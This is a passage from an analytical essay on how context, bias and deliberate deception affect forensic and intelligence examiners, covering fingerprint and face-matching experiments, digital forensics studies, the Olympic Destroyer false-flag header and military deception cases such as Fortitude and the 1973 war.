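In an experiment especially relevant to the Mayfield error, Dror and three colleagues (2012) ran database searches for fingerprints and shuffled the results before giving them to examiners. According to Stewart and Kukucka, the examiners spent more time on whichever print appeared first and were more likely to call it a match, whether or not it was one. A ranked list from a computer can thus bias examiners as a misleading case story does, even when nobody has told them anything about the suspect.

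### Newer experiments, mostly on faces

Experience may offer little protection from such effects. In a 2019 Dutch comparison, biasing information affected experienced crime scene investigators and undergraduates about equally when they examined a mock crime scene. *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material* (Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues, 2024) addressed the same question with expert and novice examiners of fingerprint evidence.

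The two 2025 face recognition experiments tested members of the public, so they can't settle the question either. But both are much larger than the 2006 experiments, and both include null results.

Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 American adults, recruited online, to compare a face from a security camera with three candidates that a facial recognition program had supposedly found. All three candidates were presumably innocent, so the correct answer was always "none of them". In one task, each candidate came with a randomly assigned biographical detail. One had convictions for similar crimes, another had been in prison when the crime took place, and the third had served in the Coast Guard.

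Of the 84 participants who picked somebody, 51% picked the man with the convictions, 26% the man whose time in prison gave him a perfect alibi, and 23% the Coast Guard veteran. The man with the alibi was therefore picked no less often than the veteran. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that inattentive participants noticed the prison term but not its dates. This is plausible, since only 21 of the 149 participants made fewer than two errors on a six-item attention check.

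The other task replaced the biographies with random confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the face with the highest score as the most similar to the camera image, but were no more likely to pick it. The three candidates received 35%, 32% and 34% of the identifications. An experimenter who recorded only the identifications would therefore have found no bias. It isn't clear why the biographies affected identifications and the scores did not. Race may explain the difference, because the faces were all Black in the biography task and all white in the score task, and most of the participants were white.

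*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) used both matching and nonmatching faces, so we can measure accuracy. Online participants, 195 in all, watched 36 short videos of people walking down a corridor. After each video, they read that a "super-recognizer", a person with exceptional memory for faces, had judged that the next photo did or did not match, or that no super-recognizer had seen it. They then saw the photo and decided for themselves whether it matched. The super-recognizers' supposed judgments were right exactly half the time.

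Dividing the published average scores by the six trials in each condition gives the share of photos that participants called a match. The last two columns show discrimination and the decision threshold, calculated from those shares. These values are approximate because the calculation pools all participants.

| Statement | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "It matches" | 84% | 25% | 1.66 | −0.14 |
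| None | 82% | 21% | 1.72 | −0.07 |
| "It doesn't match" | 76% | 17% | 1.66 | +0.14 |

The statements barely affected how well participants could tell matching faces from nonmatching faces. They shifted participants' threshold for calling a match, much as the threshold model predicts for an examiner who hears about a confession, and the negative statement shifted it more than the positive one. A correct statement that the faces matched did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no statement, but an incorrect statement that they didn't match clearly reduced it.

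The statements had no significant effect on accuracy averaged over matching and nonmatching photos. They could still have influenced people's judgments, because a threshold shift improves accuracy when the statement is right and reduces it when the statement is wrong. When statements are right half the time, these changes roughly cancel out. Curley, Breese and colleagues had hoped to learn whether skill at recognizing faces reduces the statements' influence, but only one participant scored high enough to count as a super-recognizer.

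### Whether irrelevant context can help

Curley, Munro and colleagues object to treating every effect of context as an error, because outside the laboratory context usually points to the correct answer more than half the time. They think even irrelevant context may sometimes make examiners more accurate. They also complain that most researchers have tested people without giving them the tools and scales they use at work.

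Searston, Tangen and Eva gave participants fingerprint cases with feedback, which taught them to associate a certain kind of case with a certain answer. When the association later turned out to be false, the participants' accuracy fell. This result shows that misleading context can reduce accuracy, but it doesn't show what effect reliable context would have.

The threshold model that Thompson fitted to fingerprint data suggests an answer. Here is what lowering the identification threshold from 2.97 to 2.00 would mean for 1,000 comparisons, depending on how many of the pairs really match:

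| Pairs that match | Threshold | Correct identifications | False identifications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 900 of 1,000 | 2.97 | 576 | 0.15 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 2.00 | 756 | 2.3 |
| 100 of 1,000 | 2.97 | 64 | 1.4 |
| 100 of 1,000 | 2.00 | 84 | 21 |

When nine pairs in ten match, the lower threshold yields 180 more correct identifications and about two more false ones. When one in ten matches, it yields 20 more correct identifications and about 19 more false ones. Examiners who lower their thresholds only when the police have strong independent evidence would mostly be in the first situation, so they would be right more often.

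Thompson's main reply is that lowering the threshold makes a reported identification weaker evidence, whatever the mix of cases. He derives this from the shape of two overlapping bell curves, so it doesn't depend on their exact positions. The claim is compatible with Curley, Munro and colleagues' view of accuracy, since Thompson's own model of the courts favored low thresholds when 90% of suspects were guilty.

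The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the examiner's job. She should use everything she knows if her job is to say who left the print, but she should ignore the confession if her job is to tell a court how much the print adds to the other evidence, because the court will consider the confession separately. The second description fits a fingerprint examiner better, since combining the evidence is somebody else's job.

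Stewart and Kukucka go further and argue that a correct decision based on irrelevant context "carries no value". This is true if the examiner relied entirely on the context. An examiner who only lowered her threshold still provides some evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 37 in the example above, but the court could mistakenly believe the ratio is more than ten times as large.

### Hiding and delaying information

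Telling people to disregard what they have heard is not a reliable safeguard. Dror, Charlton and Péron told their five experts to ignore the Madrid story, and four changed their decisions anyway. Most proposed safeguards therefore control what examiners learn and when they learn it.

Blinding means keeping information from the examiner altogether, and it suits facts that are irrelevant to the task, such as confessions and criminal records. Someone else, such as a case manager, has to read the file and decide what to pass on. For database searches, Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding the computer's scores and shuffling the candidates.

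Sequential unmasking controls when an examiner sees information that she needs but that could bias her, such as the suspect's reference print. She examines the crime scene evidence by itself and records what she sees before she receives the reference material, and she has to document any change she then makes to her original reading. In a DNA case, she would interpret the mixture before seeing the suspect's profile. In 2021, Dror and Kukucka proposed an expanded version that applies the same principle to other kinds of decision. It calls for avoiding irrelevant information, and for minimizing, delaying and documenting relevant information that could bias the decision.

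The FBI adopted much of this after the Mayfield case. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) describes the new procedure:

1. The examiner studies the crime scene print alone and marks its features on a photograph, noting any signs of distortion.
2. She then compares it with the reference print. If she wants to rely on a feature that she hadn't marked, she records it on a second photograph and leaves the first one unchanged.
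3. She reaches a conclusion. If she identifies a complex print, she must write down how she explains any apparent differences.
4. A second examiner, chosen by a supervisor, checks every identification. This examiner knows the first conclusion but has to document an independent examination.
5. If only one print in the case has led to a particular conclusion, another examiner repeats the comparison blind.

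The last step covers exclusions and inconclusive results as well as identifications, because a blind examiner who received only identifications would soon expect them. The supervisor chooses somebody from a different team and provides an unmarked photograph instead of an image from the database search, because the search image would reveal that the computer had proposed the candidate. The laboratory had also considered mixing in decoy prints, but creating them took too much time.

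The Mayfield case offers some evidence for recording features early, since four of the five readings that Green revised had been right the first time. The Inspector General thought Green would probably have avoided the error if he had firmly documented what he could see before making a detailed comparison. Some evidence for blind re-examination comes from the four studies in which knowing an earlier conclusion affected examiners, and from the FBI's accuracy tests, where no two examiners made the same false identification.

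Examiners working under the new rules also report that the rules make a difference. They told the Inspector General that they could not guess the original conclusion when they received a blind case. Before the Mayfield error, a second examiner almost never declined to confirm an identification, and the unit chief could not remember settling one such dispute among thousands of identifications. By 2011, all the examiners interviewed had been involved in at least a few disagreements.

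Neither safeguard would have removed the original resemblance between Mayfield's print and Daoud's. An examiner following every step would still have found ten features that seemed to agree, but without the five imaginary features, she might have given more weight to the differences.

Interviews also don't show that false identifications have become rarer, and measuring that directly would require a large study. If the new procedure cut the rate from 0.2% to 0.1% of nonmatching pairs, researchers would need about 23,000 such comparisons under each procedure to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. That is roughly twice as many as the FBI's 2025 study collected in total.

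## Digital forensic examiners: one disk, different stories, and planted traces

A digital forensic examiner looks for evidence on computers and phones. She may have hundreds of thousands of files and has to choose which to open, so a story about the case can change what she finds as well as what she concludes from it. Sunde points out in *Constructing digital evidence* that few researchers have studied how police digital examiners work.

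### One disk, four stories

Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror ran the first experiment on how case information affects digital examiners, published in 2021 as *A Hierarchy of Expert Performance (HEP) applied to digital forensics*. They recruited 53 examiners from eight countries, most of them from Norway, according to The Justice Gap. Each searched the same evidence file, which resembled an ordinary work computer with documents, emails, chats and browsing history. Each also read that somebody had leaked confidential information. The examiners had to work alone, according to Bastian's *New Study Reveals Digital Forensic Examiners Inclined to Biasability*.

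Only the information about the suspect varied. Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* and Berney-Edwards, in *Are Digital Forensics Experts prone to bias?*, describe the four versions:

| Group | What examiners heard about the suspect |
| --- | --- |
| Strong guilt | She had confessed |
| Weak guilt | She had taken the workers' side in a wage conflict |
| Innocence | The police believed that somebody had framed her |
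| Control | Nothing beyond the leak itself |

Sunde and Dror had chosen 11 traces in the file and counted how many each examiner reported. Some were harder to find than others, but an examiner with basic skills could have found any of them. Nobody found all 11. About two thirds of the examiners found between five and eight, a quarter found four or fewer, and the best four found up to ten.

The innocence group found the fewest traces, the control group came next, and the two guilt groups found the most. This order suggests contextual bias, but the difference between the two guilt groups doesn't fit that explanation well. Examiners who heard about a confession found hardly more than the control group, and Sunde and Dror conclude that the confession did not lead them to find more. The group that heard about the wage conflict found significantly more. An ambiguous motive thus seems to have had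 a larger effect than a confession, the opposite of what we would expect if examiners simply looked harder for evidence against a suspect who seemed guiltier.

Perhaps a confession makes the search feel like a formality, while an unexplained motive gives an examiner something to look for. The experiment didn't test this, and the result could also be due to chance.

It's also odd to call the extra traces a product of bias, because they really were on the disk, and the weak-guilt group did a better job by finding them. In signal detection terms, the count of traces gives a hit rate but no false-alarm rate, so we can't tell whether a story made examiners more perceptive or just more willing to report things. The innocence story is more worrying, because an examiner who believes a suspect is innocent may stop before finding the evidence that matters.

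### What 53 examiners can show

If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 13 examiners. With groups that small, the experiment would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two stories only if the true difference was about 1.1 standard deviations or more. The spread of the results suggests a standard deviation of roughly two traces, so the experiment would often miss a difference smaller than about two of the 11 traces.

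This matters most for the confession. Even if the confession and control groups had identical averages, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 1.6 fewer traces to 1.6 more. The confession had no detectable effect, but this doesn't establish that confessions don't affect digital examiners.

The positive result deserves some caution too. Four groups allow six pairwise comparisons, and without a correction, about one experiment in five will produce at least one significant difference even when the stories have no effect. Small experiments that detect a real effect also tend to overestimate its size. Having 11 traces per examiner doesn't help much, because a thorough examiner finds more traces of every kind, so the 11 results aren't independent.

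The evidence that examiners disagree with each other is stronger, since it doesn't depend on comparing the groups. Sunde and Dror measured how consistent the examiners were within each group, where everybody had the same disk and the same story. They used a coefficient for which 0.80 or more counts as strong and anything below 0.667 as inadequate. Those are the customary thresholds for Krippendorff's alpha:

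α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when everybody agrees and 0 when people agree no more than by chance. The highest values were 0.51 for the traces the confession group reported and 0.44 for those the innocence group reported. Agreement on what the traces meant and on the final conclusions was lower.

If examiners find about half of the traces, two of them would disagree on about half by chance. An alpha of 0.51 means about half as much disagreement as chance would produce, so two examiners with the same disk and the same story would still disagree about whether to report roughly one trace in four.

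In Forensic Focus' *Researcher Nina Sunde on Reducing Bias in Digital Forensic Analysis*, Sunde says that 65 examiners agreed to take part in the experiment and 53 finished, and that the field needs larger samples. She also warns against rushing to copy the safeguards that fingerprint laboratories use. Blinding an examiner to the case file is harder when the disk itself is full of emails about the case. She also compares an examiner who starts with too little context to somebody walking into a library.

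The relevance test from the National Commission on Forensic Science doesn't settle this, because it assumes that the examiner already has the evidence. A fact that is irrelevant to interpreting a trace can still help the examiner find it. The wage conflict, for example, doesn't change the content of an email, but it might be a good reason to open the suspect's emails with her colleagues before her holiday photos.

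Sunde would rather have examiners write down competing hypotheses and search for evidence on each. Many participants said they had worked from hypotheses, but the vast majority had kept them in their heads. Since the results still indicated bias, she thinks merely thinking about alternatives is probably not enough. That is plausible, but nobody randomly assigned examiners to write their hypotheses down, so the experiment can't show that writing would have helped.

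### Missing a trace and misreading one

Suppose an examiner reports that the suspect copied a secret file to a USB stick at 11 p.m., and concludes that she leaked it. A colleague who reads the report can object that the suspect often worked late and took files home. The conclusion may be biased, but the report includes both the evidence and the reasoning behind it.

Suppose the disk also contains an email in which the suspect gives a coworker her password, and the examiner never opened it. Every sentence in the report may still be accurate, so a reviewer who reads only the report has nothing to object to. Somebody has to search the disk again to catch the omission.

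Very few cases get such a search. Bauge, Ryser and colleagues, in *Evaluating the scope of peer review in digital Forensics*, surveyed 113 digital forensic practitioners and managers in Norway and the UK about seven levels of review:

| Level | What the reviewer does | Could it reveal a missed trace? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–3 | Checks the paperwork, spelling and clarity | No |
| 4 | Checks whether the conclusions follow from the reported evidence | Rarely |
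| 5–6 | Checks some or all reported findings against the data | Rarely |
| 7 | Examines all the data again, without having worked on the case | Yes |

Even a reviewer who verifies every finding at level 6 starts from the list of findings, so she is unlikely to notice what the list omits. Most review in the UK and Norway is done at the first four levels, where the reviewer reads only the report. About a third of respondents said that their units re-examine a few cases, and only about 10% in the UK and 5% in Norway said that most or all cases get at least a partial check against the data. These shares are imprecise because the answers about how many cases each level covers came from just 22 managers. The practitioners' answers fit the same pattern, since more than a third of them in each country had not done a single level 4 review in the past year.

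Lack of time is the main obstacle. One British respondent wrote that a full re-examination was "not possible with client deadlines".

A second examiner also tends to overlook the same difficult traces as the first. If two examiners each find half of the traces and agree as much as Sunde and Dror's confession group did, the second will find only about a quarter of what the first missed. Laboratories understandably want examiners to agree, but high agreement makes a second search less useful unless the examiners are also thorough.

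### The 2022 black-box study

NIST has tested digital examiners without giving them a misleading story. Guttman, Laamanen and colleagues (2022), in *Results from a Black-Box Study for Digital Forensic Examiners*, offered two mock cases to anyone who did digital forensics at work. One case involved a phone found at the scene of a possible murder, and the other involved a computer whose owner might have stolen intellectual property. Each case had 24 multiple-choice questions, and participants could skip any question without penalty.

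| | Phone | Hard drive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registered | 394 | 450 |
| Completed | 77 | 102 |
| Average correct answers, out of 24 | 19.0 | 18.5 |
| Range | 10 to 23 | 12 to 23 |
| Wrong answers, as a share of those given | 15% | 16% |

Nobody answered every question correctly in either case. The bottom row is calculated from the published counts and leaves out skipped questions. Guttman and colleagues state that they did not seek to establish an error rate for the field, which is what somebody judging a language model would want. The percentage depends on which questions they wrote, and several were harder than most casework. A quiz with more questions like "What version of Microsoft Windows is installed?", which all 102 participants got right, would have produced a much lower figure.

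The sample is also a problem. Four in five people who registered for the phone case never submitted answers, and those who gave up may have found it harder than those who finished. The researchers could not verify that all participants were working examiners. They report that completing a certification program was the only attribute associated with better scores, but 92% of the phone participants and 96% of the hard drive participants had completed one, so the comparison rests on about six people who had not in the phone case and four in the hard drive case.

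The results for individual questions are more informative than the averages, especially because participants could skip questions. An examiner who skipped a question either knew she was unsure or had run out of time, while a wrong answer would have gone into a report.

| Question | Correct | Wrong | Skipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phone: which app was involved with a deleted search term? | 19 | 40 | 18 |
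| Phone: how many Wi-Fi access points did it log? | 27 | 48 | 2 |
| Phone: when did somebody last use the Tor browser? | 46 | 7 | 24 |
| Drive: how many times was a certain program in "focus"? | 12 | 81 | 9 |
| Drive: what is the installation size of OneDrive? | 19 | 17 | 66 |
| Drive: are there any Korean word-processor documents? | 31 | 56 | 15 |

Examiners who didn't know the answer to the Tor question mostly skipped it. They almost never skipped the Wi-Fi question, and nearly two thirds of those who answered it were wrong. Guttman and colleagues note that forensic tools often extract a list of access points automatically, and that the results can vary with the tool. An examiner who reads a number from a tool's output has no particular reason to doubt it.

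Experienced examiners are also poor at predicting what their colleagues will find difficult. Three practitioners rated the difficulty of every question in advance and called the one about the deleted search term "basic", but only 25% of participants got it right.

The question about Korean documents shows that software can mislead people even when nobody intends to deceive them. The disk contained a Linux component with a file of signatures for recognizing document types, including Korean ones. Most commercial forensic tools wrongly report the signature as a document. More than half of the participants gave a wrong answer, although they had no story about the suspect that would make them want to find such a document.

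The NIST participants also had the advantage of knowing from each question what to look for, whereas Sunde and Dror's examiners had to decide for themselves what was worth reporting. The NIST participants got almost four in five answers right. Most of Sunde and Dror's examiners found between five and eight of 11 traces that required only basic skills. The disks and tasks differed too much for a direct comparison, but the results fit the idea that examiners are better at answering a question than at noticing that there is one to ask. A test that puts pointed questions to a language model would also fail to measure whether the model notices what to look for without being prompted.

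### The forged header in Olympic Destroyer

An opponent can also plant evidence to mislead investigators. During the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, attackers released malware now known as Olympic Destroyer. It temporarily paralyzed IT systems before the opening ceremony and shut down display monitors, according to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018). Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* reports that it also hit two ski resort hotels and the IT company Atos.

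Security companies rushed to work out who was responsible, and their evidence implicated different groups. Intezer, which specializes in recognizing reused code, found links to China, according to SecurityWeek. Others noticed similarities with Lazarus, a hacking group associated with North Korea. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* concluded that the overlaps provided many leads but didn't identify the culprit, and that the mixture might itself be a sign of a deliberate attempt to confuse investigators.

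Shared code is weak evidence anyway. Two of the malware's components resembled several known families because their makers had all used Mimikatz, an open-source hacking tool. The file-wiping component's deletion routine was much like one from Lazarus, but both just overwrote files with zeros in 4,096-byte blocks, which isn't distinctive.

The strongest clue was a small block of data called the Rich header. When a programmer builds a Windows program with Microsoft's standard tools, they add a coded list of the compilers and other tools used, with the number of items each one produced. Programs with identical lists probably come from the same project. The header in the wiping component exactly matched the one in earlier Lazarus malware, which Security Affairs quotes Kaspersky calling a "100% match". Kaspersky found the header in no other file it knew of, clean or malicious.

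Kaspersky's analysts found the match on February 13, four days after the attack, but distrusted it. On Securelist, the company's research site, they write that it "seemed too good to be true". They decided to check whether the list of tools was consistent with the program it came with:

1. They decoded the header. It described a small program with three C++ source files, built with Visual Studio 6, which Microsoft released in 1998.
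2. They looked at the program itself. It referred to mscoree.dll, a Windows library that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out.
3. They compared its startup code with the output of different versions of Visual Studio. Only Visual Studio 2010 produced the same code.
4. They built a nearly identical program with Visual Studio 2010. Its header was completely different, with 14 C++ items instead of three and 58 C items instead of 11.

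The header could not belong to the program. Somebody had copied it from a Lazarus sample.

A second version of the malware supported this. A user in France had uploaded it to a virus-scanning service on February 9, and its timestamp dated it to shortly after the attack on the hotels. It lacked the original's one-hour delay before shutting down a computer, and its Rich header appeared to be genuine. The analysts think the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to forge the header. Timestamps are also easy to fake, but there is no obvious reason to fake this one.

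Kaspersky also found signs of Sofacy, a group that many researchers link to the Russian government. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this attack and others.

The match looked convincing because the obvious alternative to Lazarus was coincidence. If a Lazarus program would certainly have this header, and an unrelated program would have it one time in a million, the likelihood ratio is a million. But an unrelated attacker can also copy the header on purpose. If one in 20 would do that, the probability of a match without Lazarus is about 1 in 20, and the likelihood ratio falls to about 20. Finding that no other file has the same header doesn't help, because it only makes coincidence less likely. However perfect the match, the ratio can't exceed one divided by the probability that an unrelated attacker would forge the header.

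The analysts made progress by comparing the header, which is easy to copy, with the rest of the program. Making a program built in 2010 style look throughout like one from the 1990s is much harder. Their suspicion also affected what they found, much as the wage conflict may have affected Sunde and Dror's examiners. Somebody who already believed North Korea was guilty could easily have stopped at the match and accurately reported that the headers were identical.

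We can't tell from Olympic Destroyer how often planted evidence succeeds. The forgery confused investigators for weeks, but the companies mostly published similarities rather than firm accusations, and the company that found the most convincing false clue also exposed it. We also know about this forgery only because the attackers made it badly. If the header had matched its program, it would have passed every check on the list above.

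### How case details reach examiners

Sunde and Dror gave examiners the stories on purpose, while Clarus, an EU-funded research project, has studied how such details reach digital examiners in real investigations. By April 2025, its researchers had analyzed over 100 documents, completed 19 focus groups and 75 surveys, and drawn on 29 research diaries and interviews, according to CORDIS's *Building clarity and preventing bias in digital forensic examination*. The University of Dundee's *Improved practices identified to strengthen criminal investigations* (2026) summarizes the findings from Scotland, Finland, Greece, Czechia and Portugal. It lists undocumented conversations, inconsistent terminology and unnecessary context as threats to the integrity of investigations.

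Examiners get some of the context from the official request. According to *Core Stages in the Journey*, an OpenLearn Create course based on the project, an investigator requesting a phone examination typically outlines the case, the legal basis for the search and the questions to answer. A laboratory could at least edit this document before the examiner reads it.

Much of the communication happens earlier and leaves no record, in what the researchers call "preparatory communication". An investigator phones an analyst to ask what she could realistically get from a device, how long it would take, and whether a question is too broad. Investigators prefer to call people they know or who work nearby. Such conversations are difficult to have without describing the case, and OpenLearn Create's *Formal Vs Informal Communication and Confusing Language* warns that irrelevant details and personal opinions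 can be passed on with the useful information. A junior examiner may also hesitate to question a senior officer's view of the case.

Banning the calls would be a mistake, since they also prevent misunderstandings and stop investigators from requesting the impossible. The Clarus researchers recommend keeping the calls, tracking them better, and agreeing on common terms. They also want organizations to decide in advance who needs which information and when. In OpenLearn Create's account, this includes deciding what nobody should pass on.

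This research identifies how context reaches examiners, but it doesn't measure how often a phone call changes what an examiner finds. Interviews probably couldn't measure that, because people who are biased usually don't notice. Better records would make this easier to study, and would let reviewers see what an examiner had heard before she decided where to look.

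## Intelligence services facing deliberate deception

The forger of the Olympic Destroyer header planted one clue, and investigators could take the whole program apart to check it. A government at war can feed an enemy's intelligence service false reports through several channels for months, watch how the enemy reacts, and adjust the story. The analysts who receive these reports aren't told afterwards which ones were false, so most of the evidence on how often such deception works comes from military history.

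### Why deception works

In *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, Heuer (1981), a CIA veteran, applies findings from experimental psychology to deception. Heuer observes that analysts begin watching a situation when the evidence is still vague, and the vaguer the evidence, the more people see what they expect to see. Later reports arrive one at a time, and an analyst can usually fit each into her existing view with a small adjustment, so no single report makes her start again. Once she has put a judgment in writing, she and her organization also have a reason to defend it.

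A deceiver therefore does best to strengthen a belief that the target already holds. If the enemy expects an attack in the north, it is much easier for a general to encourage that belief and attack in the south than to convince the enemy that he is coming from the south and attack in the north. Heuer argues that this approach rarely fails, because the target will explain away even genuine leaks. In his most extreme example, British intelligence tried to discredit a German agent it had secretly turned, so that its other double agents would look more trustworthy. The Germans kept believing he was loyal, however blatantly he misbehaved.

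Heuer names several more biases. Most of them help the deceiver, but some lead analysts to see deception that isn't there.

| Bias | What it means for an analyst trying to detect deception |
| --- | --- |
| First impressions of a vague situation persist | She may recognize a change later than a newcomer would |
| People judge how common something is by how easily they recall examples (availability) | Famous deceptions make deception seem more common than it is |
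| People adjust an initial estimate too little (anchoring) | New reports move her less than they should |
| People trust a few consistent reports more than many mixed ones | A deceiver who controls several channels can supply the consistency |
| People treat a fairly reliable source as either worthless or certain | She becomes overconfident in the reports she accepts |
| People overlook missing evidence | She should ask what she would expect to see if the enemy were planning an attack, and whether she has seen it |
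| Impressions survive after people learn that the evidence was false | A double agent's reports may influence her even after his exposure |
| People prefer orderly explanations to accident and blunder | She may mistake an enemy's confusion for a clever plan |
| People explain others' behavior by their character | If she thinks the enemy is devious, she will expect tricks |

An analyst who treats a report as certain when it is 80% likely to be accurate may do little harm once. But if a conclusion depends on three such reports from independent sources, the chance that all three are accurate is about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

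The list rests largely on laboratory experiments rather than on studies of analysts at work. Heuer repeated several of the experiments with intelligence analysts in training courses, but only as informal demonstrations, and he did not report the results. He also concedes that it is hard to prove a particular bias caused a particular historical mistake. His account plausibly explains how deception works but provides no error rate.

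Knowing more about the subject may not help much. Douglas MacEachin, who once headed analysis at the CIA, writes in the foreword to Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) that experts fall into the same traps as everybody else. Their mistakes can do more damage, because they and their readers have more confidence in their judgment.

### Whaley's battles

Heuer supports his theory with historical data from Barton Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969). Whaley searched the histories of 16 wars between 1914 and 1968 for operations that opened a war, a campaign or a major battle. He coded deception as present if one side acted to mislead the other, and surprise as present if the victim had not predicted a sudden military action. He found 68 strategic cases with surprise, deception or both. He added 47 smaller, tactical examples and, for comparison, 53 operations with neither.

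Whaley later enlarged the collection to 232 engagements and extended it to 1973, so percentages that people attribute to him don't all come from the same sample. These are the counts from 1969, leaving out one strategic case that he added too late for the table:

| | Strategic cases | Tactical examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deception and surprise | 49 | 25 |
| Deception without surprise | 7 | 3 |
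| Surprise without deception | 11 | 19 |
| Share of deceptions that came with surprise | 88% | 89% |
| Share of surprises that came with deception | 82% | 57% |

Heuer reports that deception succeeded in 91% of Whaley's strategic cases, slightly more than the table implies, and that 79% of the cases exploited the victim's preconceptions. The second figure fits Heuer's theory, but Whaley knew how the battles had ended when he judged what the victims had expected. To interpret the figure, we would also need to know how often victims held equally wrong beliefs when nobody tried to exploit them.

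Whaley's strategic cases can't be used to estimate how often surprise occurred without deception, because operations with neither did not qualify for inclusion. If we add the tactical examples and the 53 comparison operations, surprise occurred in 30 of 83 operations without deception (36%) and 74 of 84 with it (88%). But Whaley warns that operations with neither are grossly underrepresented. If there were really ten times as many of them, the 36% would fall to about 5%.

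Davis and Grabo's *Deception*, a 1972 talk by two US warning officers to military planners, comes with a summary of Whaley's findings. In it, Whaley tells planners that deception makes their chances of surprise eight times better. That ratio depends heavily on how many uneventful battles we include. Dividing 88% by 36% gives 2.4, while dividing it by 5% gives more than 16.

Whaley's search method probably exaggerated the association too. In the 2007 reprint, he explains that only six of his cases were already labeled as deceptions when he found them. About halfway through the research, he adopted a rule of looking closely for even faint hints of deception whenever a source reported surprise. This is a good way to find forgotten deceptions, but it also means he searched harder in the battles where somebody was surprised.

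James Skeffington, a US Marine Corps officer, avoided this kind of selection in *Military Deception in Focus* by taking a random sample of 40 battles. He found deception in 30–53% of operations, compared with earlier estimates of over 80%. Figures that high are unsurprising in a collection like Whaley's, which only included operations that involved surprise or deception. Skeffington's range doesn't measure how often deception works.

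### Why these are not analysts' error rates

Whaley's data count battles, so the success rate of nearly nine in ten for deception does not measure how often analysts are fooled. An army can be surprised even when its analysts are right. *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980) distinguishes the people who collect information from the analysts who evaluate it, the officials who decide what to pass on, and the leaders who act. Any of them can make the decisive mistake. Before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, dozens of clues reached the Russians. Stalin apparently dismissed the warnings as Allied provocations, and he threatened one of the agents who had correctly predicted the attack. Whaley counts the invasion as a successful deception regardless of what Soviet analysts thought.

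"Surprise" covers several kinds of mistake. Across 108 instances of surprise, Whaley found that victims were wrong about the place of the attack in 72%, the time in 66% and the enemy's strength in 57%. They failed to foresee that the enemy intended to attack at all in only 33%. Davis and Grabo regard recognizing that intention as the main job of a warning service. By that standard, an analyst who predicts an invasion but gets the landing site wrong has done the main job, even though the case still counts as a surprise.

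Failed deceptions are harder to find in the archives than successful ones. If the target misses or discards a planted clue, there may be no trace of it in the target's files. Whaley's strategic and tactical lists together include only ten deceptions that failed to produce surprise. If another 40 failures left no record, the success rate would be 60% rather than 88%.

The data also omit days when no attack was coming, so they provide no false-alarm rate from which to calculate d′. Individual cases better show what analysts did with their evidence.

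### Normandy, 1944

By the spring of 1944, the Germans knew that the Allies would invade France and thought the most likely place was the Pas de Calais, where the English Channel is narrowest. The Allies planned to land in Normandy, and their deception plan, Fortitude South, encouraged the German belief. According to Daniel and colleagues, the Allies simulated troop concentrations in southeast England and reinforced the story with agents' reports, rumors and bombing.

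German analysts thus had radio traffic and spy reports that all seemed to describe an army preparing to cross to Calais. They accepted much of it and believed the Allies had many more divisions in Britain than existed. The Normandy landing on June 6 did not refute the story, because the Allies had presented it as a preliminary attack to draw German forces away from Calais. Strong German forces stayed near Calais for another six weeks, waiting for an invasion the Allies never intended.

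British files that the government kept secret until the 1970s showed that the reports had agreed so well because British intelligence controlled the German agents in Britain. An Allied planner wrote in September 1944 that an enemy reacts only when a second source confirms the first, so the deceivers supplied both. Suppose each report is five times as probable if the army is real as if it isn't. Three independent reports would multiply the odds that it is real by 125. If one office in London wrote all three, the second and third add almost nothing, so the three together multiply the odds by only about five. The Germans had good reason to look for confirmation, but they mistakenly treated the sources as independent.

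The effect of the deception is less certain. The Germans already expected an invasion at Calais, and Daniel and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether they would have kept their forces there without the deception. They also weren't completely convinced, since they kept troops along the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg. Fortitude is still good evidence that analysts can accept a large body of false information.

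### The October 1973 war

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973. Israeli military intelligence had rated war improbable until the day before, despite many warnings. Its analysts knew that Egyptian and Syrian forces were massing near the front lines, and that the families of Soviet advisers were suddenly leaving both countries. But they believed Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to challenge Israel's, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. They took the Egyptian buildup for an exercise and explained the Syrian one as fear of an Israeli attack.

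The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, reported in 1974 that the service had received ample warning and had held too firmly to this belief, which became known as "the Concept". The belief came from good information about Egyptian thinking, but President Sadat had changed his mind in late 1972 and settled for a limited war that didn't require control of the skies.

American analysts also failed to predict the attack. Heuer cites a secret US review in which they said they had hastily compared each day's reports with the previous day's and had not reconsidered the accumulated evidence. Suppose, for example, that the odds of war are 1 to 100, and five independent signs arrive, each three times as likely if war is coming as if it is not. Together they raise the odds to 243 to 100, so war is more likely than not. An analyst who weighs each sign alone against the original odds never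 gets above 3 to 100 and can reasonably dismiss every one.

The signs in 1973 were not independent, however. An exercise could explain the troops, bridging equipment and radio traffic together, so a long list of military preparations was weaker evidence than it looked. The departure of the Soviet families was more useful because an exercise didn't explain it. The number of warnings an analyst ignored, which critics often count after a surprise attack, is therefore a poor measure of how badly she erred.

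A false alarm may also have made the analysts more skeptical. In spring 1973, Israel had taken costly precautions against an attack that did not come, and the head of military intelligence had called war improbable then too. Whaley found earlier false alarms in 17 of 102 instances of surprise, compared with 3 of 61 operations without surprise. In at least five of the 17, some early warnings had been correct when the source gave them, but the attacker then postponed the operation.

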